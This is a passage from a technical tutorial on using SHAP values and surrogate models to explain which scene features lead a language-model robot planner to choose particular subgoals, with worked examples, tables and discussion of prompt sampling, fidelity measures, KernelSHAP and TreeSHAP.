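For example, the robot's pool could have three entries, with made-up embeddings of only four numbers to keep the arithmetic short. "Fetch the key" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "unlock the door" is (0, 1, 0, 0) and "clear the path" is (0, 0, 1, 0). The fourth number represents content that the pool doesn't cover.

The reply "get the key from the table" has the embedding (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0). Its length is √0.91, or 0.954, so its similarity to "fetch the key" is 0.9 / 0.954 = 0.94. The other two replies are "pick up the key so that the door can be opened", with embedding (0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0), and "ask someone where the key is", with embedding (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8).

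| Reply | Fetch the key | Unlock the door | Clear the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the key from the table | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Pick up the key so that the door can be opened | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Ask someone where the key is | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The first two replies both correctly become "fetch the key", though the second is a less clear match because it mentions the door. Asking for help is a different objective, but it also becomes "fetch the key" because that entry is the closest of three poor matches. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues describe no minimum similarity, so their procedure would always return some entry.

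This error also affects the attributions. Suppose the model asks for help in 20 per cent of replies when the door is locked, the key is out of view and the path is clear. The recorded probability of "fetch the key" in that scene is then 0.70 instead of 0.50. If the other seven scenes are unaffected, the locked door's Shapley value rises from 0.467 to 0.533, the visible key's falls from 0.217 to 0.183, and the blocked path's falls from −0.083 to −0.117. The visible key seems to matter less because the records omit the model's requests for help when the key is out of view.

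With a minimum similarity of 0.6, the third reply would go into an "other" category, and a large "other" category would be a sign that the pool needs extending. But a cutoff cannot catch a wrong match that has high similarity. "Go to the closed red door" and "go to the locked red door" differ by one word, so their embeddings may be close enough for a small change of phrasing to switch the label. The analyst should therefore check a sample of the matches by hand.

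### How often the models named the expected subgoal

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested three open models, Llama3-70b, Qwen1.5-72b-chat and DeepSeek-coder-33b, all old by 2026 standards. They drew 1,000 random levels from each of six MiniGrid environments and compared each model's subgoals, in order, with the correct ones supplied by an *oracle*. A subgoal counted as correct if its text named the right object and, where relevant, the right colour.

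| Environment | Subgoals per level | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoomN2S4 | 2 | 93.0% | 55.9% | 25.7% |
| MultiRoomN4S5 | 4 | 54.8% | 35.2% | 16.3% |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 90.6% |
| KeyCorridorS6R3 | 3 | 93.2% | 95.9% | 76.2% |
| ObstructedMaze1Dlh | 3 | 98.8% | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| ObstructedMaze1Dlhb | 4 | 48.6% | 48.2% | 51.8% |

Accuracy on coordinates ranged from 12 per cent to just under 99 per cent. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the models do well on logical sequences, such as fetching a key, unlocking a door and then retrieving a ball, but struggle when the order depends on how rooms connect. The scoring may exaggerate some failures because it compares the lists position by position, so a model that leaves out the first subgoal can lose credit for later ones it named correctly.

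These figures compare the language model with an ideal planner, which is the wrong comparison for explaining the model. A surrogate for SHAP should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct choices, so if Llama goes for the wrong door, the recorded label should be that door.

### A surrogate built for another purpose

Training an agent can take hundreds of thousands of episodes, and querying a language model at the start of each would be slow and expensive. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues therefore built what they call a surrogate of the language model. For each new level, it starts from the oracle's list of subgoals and draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each one. If the number falls below a threshold, it replaces the subgoal with a wrong one, such as another object in the level or a different square. The printed algorithm labels the threshold as the model's accuracy, but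 a higher threshold produces more replacements, so it must be the error rate. For Llama in KeyCorridorS6R3, the surrogate replaces about 7 subgoals in 100.

Agents trained on the surrogate's imperfect subgoals and then guided by the real Llama had average success rates of 78 to 98 per cent, depending on the encoding, compared with 63 to 73 per cent for agents trained on the oracle's perfect subgoals. With DeepSeek as the guide, the rates were 86 to nearly 100 per cent for surrogate-trained agents and 55 to 74 per cent for oracle-trained agents. Llama's subgoals also reduced training steps by 90 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier teacher-student methods, which failed to solve several of the environments even after a billion steps. Once trained, agents no longer needed subgoals in their input if they had been rewarded for reaching them during training.

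The surrogate reproduces how often the model errs but not where the errors occur. If errors were independent, as the algorithm assumes, Llama would get all three subgoals right in 0.932³, or 81 per cent, of KeyCorridorS6R3 levels. The actual figure was 80.6 per cent, so the assumption fits well there. In ObstructedMaze1Dlhb, the same calculation gives 0.486⁴, or about 56 levels in 1,000, but Llama got none entirely right. In MultiRoomN4S5, it gives about 90 in 1,000, but Llama got 166. The errors in these two environments follow a pattern, which an explanation of the model would need to capture.

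SHAP needs a function from the scene's features to the model's choice. In this surrogate, the features affect the output only through the oracle. Suppose the robot's oracle always gives "fetch the key" first when the door is locked and something else first when it is unlocked, and the surrogate replaces 10 per cent of subgoals with one of the other two entries in the pool, chosen with equal probability. The probability of "fetch the key" is then 0.90 when the door is locked and 0.05 when it is unlocked. The Shapley values are 0.85 for the locked door and exactly zero for the other two facts, compared with 0.467, 0.217 and −0.083 for the language model. The surrogate therefore cannot show how the language model responds to a visible key. A model trained on the recorded levels and replies from which Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues calculated the error rate would be more useful for SHAP, because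 it could learn which scenes lead to which subgoals.

### Why a subgoal was chosen and whether it works

One result conflicts with the rest of the study. In KeyCorridorS6R3, DeepSeek was the least accurate of the three models at naming objects, yet with object and text encodings its subgoals trained the most successful agents. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that its wrong subgoals were often closer to the agent, so it could reach them early and learn to follow instructions. They report support from a further experiment in which agents practised on nearby subgoals for a million steps before normal training. Whatever the reason, why DeepSeek named an object is a separate question from why that object was useful.

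Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish an agent's *behaviour*, meaning how it acts in a given state, from the *outcome*, usually the total reward it can expect. In their example, a vehicle reaches a junction where a road sign gives the direction and distance to its destination. The vehicle turns right because the sign points right; if it couldn't see the direction, it would choose at random. Seeing the direction therefore raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, so for behaviour the direction gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and the distance gets zero. But both roads are equally long, so the expected reward is 8 whichever of these features the vehicle can see, and both get a Shapley value of zero for the outcome.

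At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The expected reward is 9 with the direction visible and 4 without it, so the direction contributes 5.

Knowing a feature can also make both good and bad choices more likely. In a small grid world from an earlier paper, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found a square where the agent's horizontal position contributed more than its vertical position to the probability of the best action. The two contributed equally to performance, because knowing the horizontal position also made the worst action more likely.

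The same distinction applies to the robot. Let s_g be the probability that the robot gets through the door in the real scene if the plan starts with subgoal g. Suppose that changing a fact in the prompt affects only the choice of first subgoal, while the scene itself and the robot's later behaviour stay the same. Beechey and colleagues make a similar assumption when they hide features only in the state under study. By linearity, feature i's attribution for success is then

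$$\phi_i^{\text{success}} = \sum_g s_g\,\phi_i^{(g)}$$

where the last term is its attribution for subgoal g. If every subgoal works equally well, the sum is zero for every feature, as at the first junction. Now suppose the robot can't easily reach the key until it has cleared the path, so that it succeeds 40 per cent of the time after starting with the key and 80 per cent after starting with anything else. Each attribution for "fetch the key" is then multiplied by 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The locked door gets −0.187, the visible key −0.087 and the blocked path +0.033. The two facts that push the model towards the key make success less likely, and mentioning the blocked path helps.

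Asking the model how likely its plan is to work only gets a prediction, which Beechey and colleagues explain separately from the outcome itself. Their earlier paper gives an example. In a grid where moving north is always best, the agent's vertical position contributes −0.5 to the predicted reward in one square, because knowing it lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8. The actual reward stays at 8, since the agent moves north whether or not it knows its vertical position.

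A surrogate trained on prompts and first subgoals can explain only the model's behaviour. To explain success, the analyst also needs to know how often each subgoal works, which requires running or simulating the plans.

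## Collecting input-output pairs and training the surrogate

With only eight possible scenes, the robot's planner does not need a surrogate. But suppose the prompt also gives five measurements, such as the distance to the key and the battery charge, each with ten possible values. That makes 2³ × 10⁵ = 800,000 scenes, too many to query one by one.

### The procedure

1. Choose the features and the values that each can take.
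2. Sample combinations of those values.
3. Write each combination as a prompt.
4. Send each prompt to the language model several times, in separate calls, so that no reply can influence the next.
5. Match each reply to a subgoal in the pool, or to "other".
6. Fit a model to most of the prompts that predicts the probability of each subgoal.
7. Test its predictions on the remaining prompts.

In pseudocode:

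```
for i = 1 to 20000:
    x[i] = sample_features()
    prompt = write_prompt(x[i])
    for j = 1 to 10:
        reply = query(language_model, prompt)
        y[i, j] = match_to_pool(reply)      # or "other"
```

train, test = split_by_prompt(x, y, 80%, 20%)
surrogate = fit(train)        # one probability per subgoal
report fidelity(surrogate, test)
```

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, used 20,000 prompts with ten replies each when they asked language models to estimate patients' risk of heart disease. For the robot, three rows of the finished table might look like this, without the columns for the five measurements:

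| Door locked | Key in view | Path blocked | Fetch the key | Unlock the door | Clear the path | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The last four columns count the ten replies. All ten have to go in the same set, either training or test. If a prompt has replies in both sets, a flexible surrogate can memorise that prompt, and the test will overstate its accuracy.

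The wording of the prompts can also affect the replies. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge how well freelancers fitted advertised projects by giving the probability of hiring each one. They warn that asking for a "quality score" might have led the model to weigh other factors. The robot's prompts should therefore use the planner's normal wording. If that wording varies in practice, the analyst can vary it at random and record it as another feature.

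### Features that cannot vary freely

The surrogate should not include a feature that can be calculated from the others. Han and colleagues left total cholesterol out of their regression because they had calculated it from three other blood values, so no amount of data could separate its effect from theirs.

Other features are only partly dependent on each other. On the freelance platform, someone who has completed no projects cannot have a rating or a badge. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore combined the number of projects, the rating and the badge into a single reputation feature with five permitted values. This keeps impossible combinations out of the prompts, but the combined feature gets only one attribution, which doesn't show whether the badge or the rating mattered. The robot's analyst would have to decide whether to combine "key in view" and "key already in the gripper" in the same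 way.

### Designed prompts and logged prompts

An analyst who has a log of the planner's past prompts and replies can train a surrogate without querying the planner again, but features in a log tend to be correlated. Suppose the robot works in a building where the key always hangs beside a locked door and the path is always clear. The log then contains only scenes with both a locked door and a visible key, where the probability of "fetch the key" is 0.90, and scenes with neither, where it is 0.10.

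A decision tree that uses only the door and one that uses only the key both fit this log perfectly, but the first attributes all of the 0.80 difference to the door and the second attributes it all to the key. A linear model with equal coefficients gives each 0.40. The correct Shapley values, calculated from the full table of eight scenes, are 0.55 for the door and 0.25 for the key, but nothing in the log favours them over the other three answers.

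An analyst can overcome less extreme correlations with more data. If two features have a correlation of r, the variance of their coefficients in a linear regression is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, the analyst needs about five times as many prompts to get the same precision.

Designed prompts avoid this because the analyst sets each feature independently. Hoffmann and colleagues generated every combination of their chosen values, a *full factorial design*, which produced 172,800 pairs from 10,800 freelancer profiles and 16 project descriptions. With 800,000 scenes, the robot's analyst would have to sample at random, as Han and colleagues did. They drew numerical values from broad distributions that covered healthy and unhealthy patients, and split categories such as sex equally. They also point out that a language model may have seen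 real records during training and could answer questions about them from memory.

Many designed scenes are unusual, however. A surrogate trained on them uses much of its capacity on situations the planner will rarely encounter, and Hoffmann and colleagues concede that their data do not represent the platform. A log covers situations the planner does encounter, but it may contain too little variation. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trained surrogates on the recorded play of agents in video games. One agent made the same move throughout its recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man, so every surrogate matched it and none could show what the move depended on.

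Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, combine the two sources. They fit a decision tree to an agent's recorded behaviour, then let the tree act and add the situations it reaches, labelled with what the agent would do there. This corrects the tree in situations that its mistakes lead to and the log doesn't cover, but it requires new queries to the agent. For the robot, a reasonable plan is to train on designed prompts and test on both designed and logged ones. A surrogate that does well on the designed prompts but badly on the logged ones has probably missed something that matters in ordinary use.

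### One reply or many

With a budget of 200,000 calls, the analyst could send 20,000 prompts ten times each or 200,000 prompts once. Let N be the number of prompts and m the number of replies to each. A linear surrogate's errors have two parts: the randomness of a single reply, with variance σ², and the surrogate's own misfit, with variance τ², which stays the same however often the analyst repeats a prompt. If both are roughly constant across prompts, the variance of a coefficient is proportional to

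$$\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m}{N} = \frac{m\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{Nm}$$

For a fixed number of calls Nm, this is smallest when m = 1. In the robot's original eight scenes, σ² averages 0.16 and a linear fit has a τ² of about 0.006. With values like these, sending each prompt ten times would give a variance about 30 per cent higher than sending ten times as many prompts once each.

Repetition helps even less when the model nearly always gives the same answer. Hoffmann and colleagues scored each pair three times, using 518,400 calls in total, and the score changed between runs for only 2.48 per cent of pairs. Treating ten copies of one reply as ten independent observations also makes confidence intervals too narrow, because the standard errors will be about a third of the correct size.

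A surrogate can learn probabilities from individual outcomes, so a single reply to each prompt is enough for training. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) recommend logistic regression, which can be fitted this way, for yes-or-no scores. For closed models, they suggest repeating each prompt with different random seeds to estimate how often the model is correct.

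The test prompts need repeated replies, because otherwise the analyst cannot tell the surrogate's errors from the planner's randomness. The analyst could collect one reply to each of 19,000 training prompts and ten replies to each of 1,000 test prompts. This takes 29,000 calls instead of the 200,000 needed for ten replies to every prompt, but the surrogate learns from far fewer replies.

### One surrogate for all scenes, or one for each

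The procedure above gives a *global* surrogate, which covers every scene. A *local* surrogate approximates the language model only near one prompt. *ProxySPEX* (2025) builds a local surrogate for text by masking random subsets of the prompt's parts, recording the language model's output for each altered prompt, and fitting an ensemble of trees to the results.

A local surrogate can be simpler, because a simple function can often approximate a complicated one over a small range. It also works for free text, which has no fixed list of features shared by all prompts. But every new prompt needs its own data, so the analyst loses the main advantage of a surrogate, which is making fewer queries to the language model.

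The training inputs also have to cover the range of coalitions that SHAP will evaluate. If each of 20 parts has an even chance of being kept, only about 2 in 10,000 subsets keep two parts or fewer. These small coalitions have large weights in the Shapley formula, so the surrogate would have little training data where its accuracy matters most. The analyst can deliberately add small and large coalitions to the training set.

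Zhang and colleagues fit one global decision tree for each agent and use it to give local explanations. To explain an action, they follow the path from the root to the leaf that the current situation reaches, and use the conditions on that path, such as whether the agent has explored a certain room. These conditions show which facts the tree used, but they don't divide a probability among those facts as SHAP does.

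### Whether earlier subgoals are features

So far the surrogate has predicted only the first subgoal. To explain the second, the analyst could include the first as a feature. The attributions would then show how the surrogate's prediction depends on both the input and the first subgoal, rather than on the input alone.

Political scientists face the same problem in surveys where people choose between invented candidates. A candidate's position on taxes may lead a respondent to guess the candidate's party. If the survey also states the party, the measured effect of the tax position excludes any influence it would have had through that guess. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, call this a *controlled effect*, in contrast to the *total effect*, which includes that influence.

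Suppose the robot's second subgoal is "unlock the door" with probability 0.90 if the first was "fetch the key" and 0.20 otherwise, whatever the scene. Without the first subgoal as a feature, the value of a coalition S is 0.20 + 0.70 v(S), where v(S) is the old probability of fetching the key first. Each attribution is therefore 0.70 times its earlier value:

| Feature | First subgoal left out | First subgoal included |
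|---|---|---|
| Door locked | 0.327 | 0 |
| Key in view | 0.152 | 0 |
| Path blocked | −0.058 | 0 |
| First subgoal is "fetch the key" | not a feature | 0.70 |

The zeros are correct because, once the robot has decided to fetch the key, the scene makes no further difference to the second step. But they would mislead someone who wanted to know which facts led to the whole plan. The analyst should include earlier subgoals as inputs to explain a step given the plan so far, and leave them out to explain how the scene shaped that step.

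If the earlier subgoal is a feature, it has to vary independently of the scene. In ordinary replies it depends on the scene, because the model chose it in response. The analyst can write the earlier subgoal into the prompt ("the first step is to clear the path") and ask the model for the next one, although a model may continue an imposed plan differently from its own. Aklin and colleagues split a total effect into its parts by adding a second experiment that measures how respondents infer one attribute from another, but they still need the usual assumptions of causal mediation analysis.

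### Linear models, trees and networks

Training a surrogate means finding a model g that stays close to the language model h without becoming too complicated. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between a loss L, which measures how far g is from h, and a penalty R for complexity:

$$\min_{g}\; L(g, h) + \lambda R(g)$$

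A larger λ gives a simpler surrogate. The choice of model family limits which interactions g can represent, and also which SHAP algorithm the analyst can use:

| Surrogate | Interactions it can express | SHAP algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | Only those the analyst adds as products of features | A simple formula for each feature |
| Single decision tree | Among features on the same path, up to the tree's depth | TreeSHAP, exact |
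| Boosted trees | Up to the depth of each tree, added over many trees | TreeSHAP, exact |
| Small neural network | Any, given enough units and data | KernelSHAP or Deep SHAP, usually approximate |

*Boosted trees* are trees fitted one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. If the surrogate is a neural network, the analyst can use Deep SHAP because they have access to its weights.

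The robot's eight original scenes show what a missing interaction costs. A linear regression on their probabilities gives

$$g = 0.075 + 0.475\,L + 0.225\,K - 0.075\,B$$

With the all-absent scene as the baseline, the linear model's attributions for the full scene are its coefficients, 0.475, 0.225 and −0.075, which are very close to the correct values of 0.467, 0.217 and −0.083. The fit explains 93 per cent of the variance. But a linear model gives the visible key 0.225 in every scene that has one, although the key adds only 0.10 when the door is unlocked. Adding the product of L and K as a term corrects this. A tree of depth three can reproduce all eight probabilities exactly.

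Real prompts show similar effects. Lauziere and colleagues asked two open models for the sum of 3 and 2, using 8,192 prompts that paired every subset of ten worked examples, half of them wrong, with each of eight instruction options, one of them blank. A regression without interactions explained 72 per cent of the variation in Mistral-7B's score and 76 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B's. Including interactions among up to four examples raised these figures to as much as 86 and 80 per cent. Most of the selected interactions between two wrong examples were positive, meaning that a second wrong example did less additional harm than it would have done alone, an effect that a purely additive surrogate would miss.

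Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that a linear regression explained 90 per cent of the variation in hiring scores. Whether interactions matter depends on the task, so it makes sense to fit a linear model first and see how much a more flexible one improves on it.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the depth of the trees. A tree of depth d has up to 2ᵈ leaves, and with yes-or-no features, each leaf can produce up to 2ᵈ products. *ProxySPEX* therefore bounds the number of terms in T trees at the order of T × 4ᵈ, which is 6,400 for 100 trees of depth three. However, about 200 terms were enough to match the full ensemble on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. *ProxySPEX* also reports that its trees approximated the language model better than LASSO, a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero.

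Flexible surrogates need a limit on their complexity. *ProxySPEX* tunes its trees by five-fold cross-validation, which fits the model on four fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) uses a random forest, an average of many trees fitted separately, to imitate a neural network that scores essays. The forest has 100 trees with a maximum depth of ten.

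The surrogate should predict a separate probability for each subgoal, because subgoal numbers, like MiniGrid's object codes, are only labels. Qian and colleagues numbered the 18 moves in RoadRunner and fitted a linear regression to the numbers, rounding its output to the nearest move. The linear regression scored almost zero in the game, while decision trees and logistic regression kept most of the agent's score or slightly exceeded it.

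### Measuring fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the language model's. Perfect fidelity requires them to agree on every possible input, and 800,000 scenes are too many to check. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes an algorithm that turns a random forest into the smallest single tree with identical outputs, but it requires access to the forest's structure. The analyst can't see a closed language model's structure, so they can only measure fidelity on a sample.

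For probabilities, the usual measure is *R-squared*. If y_i is the share of replies to test prompt i that chose a given subgoal, and g(x_i) is the surrogate's prediction,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than predicting the average share ȳ every time. The value depends on how varied the test prompts are. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures it for local surrogates on random variations of a single input, so its results are not comparable with a value calculated over all scenes.

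*Agreement* is the share of test prompts for which the surrogate's most probable subgoal is also the language model's most frequent one. It is easy to understand but ignores how probable that subgoal is under either model. If fetching the key is the subgoal in seven of the language model's ten replies to a prompt, surrogate probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 for that subgoal count as equally good, although SHAP values calculated from them would differ greatly.

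*Log loss* uses the whole probability. For M recorded replies, where q_k is the probability that the surrogate gave to the subgoal in reply k, it is

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \log q_k$$

A lower log loss is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. The linear regression above gives "fetch the key" a probability of exactly 0 when only the path is blocked. The planner fetches the key first in one out of ten such scenes, so a single such reply in the test data makes the log loss infinite. Logistic regression avoids this because its probabilities never reach 0 or 1.

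None of these measures can reach its ideal value if the language model's replies are random. Even a surrogate that knew the true probabilities p could not predict which subgoal the next reply would contain. With m replies per test prompt, the highest R-squared one can expect is about

$$R^2_{\max} \approx \frac{V}{V + \overline{p(1-p)}/m}$$

where V is the variance of the true probabilities across prompts and the bar denotes an average. In the robot's eight original scenes, V is 0.076 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.161. The table compares a perfect surrogate with one that ignores the scene, counting only whether the first subgoal is "fetch the key":

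| Measure | Surrogate that ignores the scene | Perfect surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared, one reply per prompt | 0 | 0.32 |
| R-squared, ten replies per prompt | 0 | 0.83 |
| R-squared, 100 replies per prompt | 0 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with one new reply | 61% | 76% |
| Log loss | 0.668 | 0.494 |

An R-squared of 0.30 would therefore be excellent with one reply per prompt but poor with a hundred. A reported fidelity figure is hard to judge without the ceiling. In practice the analyst doesn't know p, but can estimate the ceiling from the repeated replies to the test prompts.

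A surrogate can also fall short because the function is hard to imitate. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reverses the roles by having a language model build surrogates for 32 small medical prediction models by querying them. These models always return the same output for the same input, so randomness doesn't explain the surrogates' errors. R-squared averaged 0.977 for boosted trees and 0.923 for neural networks, although the researchers had expected tree-based models to be the hardest to describe.

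A surrogate can perform well on a task without being faithful to the model it imitates. For one agent in a lunar-landing game, Qian and colleagues' decision tree chose the agent's action in 78 per cent of states and logistic regression in 73 per cent. But the tree earned only 46 per cent of the agent's reward, while logistic regression earned 198 per cent. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure. That makes sense if the goal is to replace the agent, but a surrogate that lands the craft far better than the agent is a poor guide to why the agent acted as it did.

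The analyst should measure the surrogate's fidelity before looking at any attributions, as *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* does. The test prompts should include some that mix features of a real scene with features of the baseline, since SHAP will evaluate the surrogate on such mixtures. High fidelity still does not guarantee correct attributions, because surrogates that fit equally well can produce different ones.

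### When the surrogate is cheaper

Collecting ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts takes a one-time total of 200,000 calls to the language model. Explaining a scene with eight features without the surrogate takes 2,560 calls each time, because each of the 256 coalitions needs ten replies. The surrogate therefore takes fewer calls overall from the 79th explanation onward.

The break-even point depends on the direct method. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) runs SHAP directly on language models that classify financial records. To save calls, it adds the features in only four random orders, and it condenses the background data to five rows. The SHAP library runs through each order forwards and backwards, which takes 17 evaluations for eight features, or 68 for four orders. With ten replies per prompt, the comparison becomes:

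| Direct method | Calls per explanation | Surrogate cheaper from explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 coalitions, one baseline | 2,560 | 79 |
| All 256 coalitions, five background rows | 12,800 | 16 |
| Four orders, one baseline | 680 | 295 |
| Four orders, five background rows | 3,400 | 59 |

A smaller training set lowers the break-even point. With the 29,000 calls suggested earlier, the surrogate would require fewer total calls than the exact single-baseline method from the 12th explanation onward.

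This calculation holds only if each explanation needs new calls. Eight yes-or-no features with a fixed baseline would form only 256 scenes. Once the analyst had queried them all, using 2,560 calls, further explanations would need no new calls, so the surrogate could never make up for its extra training calls.

Time may matter as much as the number of calls. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues report language-model query speeds of 0.2 to 0.5 per second, so 200,000 sequential calls would take between five and twelve days. Running many calls in parallel shortens this. Once trained, the surrogate is fast, and Han and colleagues measured theirs at 900 to 2,100 times the speed of the language models. But the analyst has to collect new data whenever the provider replaces the model, and for explaining a single puzzling plan, querying the planner directly is the better choice.

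## Computing the attributions with KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Once the analyst has a surrogate, computing SHAP values takes no further calls to the language model. The Shapley formula still requires the surrogate's output for every coalition, and 20 features form more than a million. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of coalitions, and it works with any surrogate because it uses only inputs and outputs. TreeSHAP works only with decision trees and tree ensembles, but it uses their structure to calculate exact values quickly.

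### KernelSHAP as a regression

Lundberg and Lee showed that a linear regression with the right weights has the Shapley values as its coefficients. To explain one subgoal's probability in one scene, KernelSHAP takes these steps:

1. Choose a set of coalitions.
2. For each coalition, build an input that takes the present features from the scene and the absent ones from a background row.
3. Run the surrogate on that input. If there are several background rows, repeat this for each and average the outputs.
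4. Give each coalition a weight that depends on its size.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts a coalition's value from the features it contains.

With M features in total, a coalition of s features has the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

The denominator of the KernelSHAP weight is zero for the empty and full coalitions, which makes their weights infinite, so the regression has to match the outputs for both exactly. Its intercept therefore equals the *base value*, the output when every feature is absent, and its coefficients sum to the scene's output minus the base value.

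For the robot's three facts, coalitions of one or two features each have the weight 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, so all six count equally. The base value is 0.10, and the coefficients must sum to 0.60.

Each coalition then suggests a value for one coefficient. The locked door alone adds 0.40 to the base value, which suggests 0.40 for L. The locked door and the visible key together add 0.80, which leaves −0.20 for B if the total is to be 0.60. Every feature gets one suggestion from the coalition that contains only that feature and another from the coalition that lacks only that feature:

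| Feature | Suggested when alone | Suggested when the only one missing | Average | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.467 |
| Key in view | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.217 |
| Path blocked | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.083 |

The averages sum to 0.55, which is 0.05 too low. Because the weights are equal, the best fit spreads the missing 0.05 evenly, adding 0.0167 to each average. The results equal the Shapley values from the full formula.

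LIME, an older explanation method, fits a similar regression with weights that its designers chose by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee point out that, because of these weights, LIME's coefficients generally differ from the Shapley values and so violate local accuracy or consistency.

### Sampling when there are many features

The exact regression uses all 2ᴹ coalitions, so it requires no less computation than the Shapley formula. Leaving out most of the coalitions reduces the computation, and the weights indicate which ones to keep. With 20 features, the 40 coalitions that contain or lack exactly one feature carry 30 per cent of the total weight, while the 184,756 coalitions with ten features carry 3 per cent.

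KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, then fits an ordinary regression to the sample. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied the error by explaining the same prediction from census data 250 times. Nearly all of it was variance, or random scatter around the correct values, rather than bias. They also derived a provably unbiased version, but its estimates scattered much more, and they recommend the original. They estimate the variance during sampling so the analyst can tell when to stop.

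Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. In a simulation with four features, their formula predicted the spread of 1,000 repeated estimates well with 256 or more draws. That was an easy test, because four features have only 14 middle coalitions, and each appeared many times in the sample. Mayer and Wüthrich also note that a very unlucky sample may not determine the attributions. For example, if every draw contains only the locked door, the regression cannot divide the remainder between the key and the path.

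*Paired sampling* reduces the error for the same number of evaluations. For each coalition drawn, the analyst also evaluates its complement, the set of features the coalition lacks. Suppose the robot's analyst can run four evaluations besides the empty and full coalitions. Four independent draws might be {L}, {K}, {B} and {K} again. The regression then gives 0.44 for L, 0.12 for K and 0.04 for B, which is the wrong sign for the blocked path. Drawing {L} and {K} and adding their complements, {K, B} and {L, B}, gives 0.45, 0.20 and −0.05. The paired sample is more accurate because it includes the door and the key both when few other facts are present and when many are.

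Covert and Lee proved that pairing reduces the variance of their unbiased version if the value function meets a certain condition, and found a similar improvement for ordinary KernelSHAP in experiments. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that if features interact at most in pairs, paired KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values once the sample determines a solution. Their result doesn't apply to the robot's planner, whose eight probabilities include a three-way interaction of −0.10, but it does apply to a surrogate that adds up trees of depth two, since no path involves more than two features. The R package kernelshap uses paired sampling for more than eight features and computes exact values for eight or fewer. According to its release notes on ModelOriented's site, it no longer offers unpaired sampling.

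KernelSHAP needs thousands of evaluations, which a surrogate can run quickly. By default, the SHAP library's implementation evaluates 2M + 2,048 coalitions for M features, or 2,088 for 20 features. At one second per call and ten replies per coalition, the language model would take almost six hours. A surrogate needs only one evaluation per coalition, because it always gives the same output for the same input. If it is a thousand times as fast as the language model, it takes about two seconds. With 100 background rows, it needs 208,800 evaluations, which take under four minutes.

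Since version 0.47, the library's KernelSHAP by default selects ten features and fits the regression only to those. With 20 features, an attribution of zero may therefore mean that the software left the feature out, not that the feature has no effect. The analyst can turn this selection off.

### How TreeSHAP follows the paths

Suppose the analyst has fitted this small tree to 100 training rows. It predicts the probability of "fetch the key":

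```
Is the door locked?
    no:   0.10                       (60 rows)
    yes:  Is the key in view?
              no:   0.50             (10 rows)
              yes:  0.90             (30 rows)
```

The tree has no split on the blocked path, so it is only a rough copy of the planner. The scene to be explained has a locked door and a visible key, and the tree outputs 0.90 for it.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes the *path-dependent* version of TreeSHAP, which computes the value of a coalition by walking down the tree. If the feature at a split is present in the coalition, the walk takes the branch that matches the scene; otherwise it takes both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way.

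If both features are absent, the result is the average over all training rows:

$$0.60 \times 0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.30 \times 0.90 = 0.38$$

If only L is present, the walk takes the locked branch and then averages over the key, which was in view in 30 of the 40 rows there. That gives 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.80. If only K is present, the walk averages over the door and gives 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.42. The attributions are then

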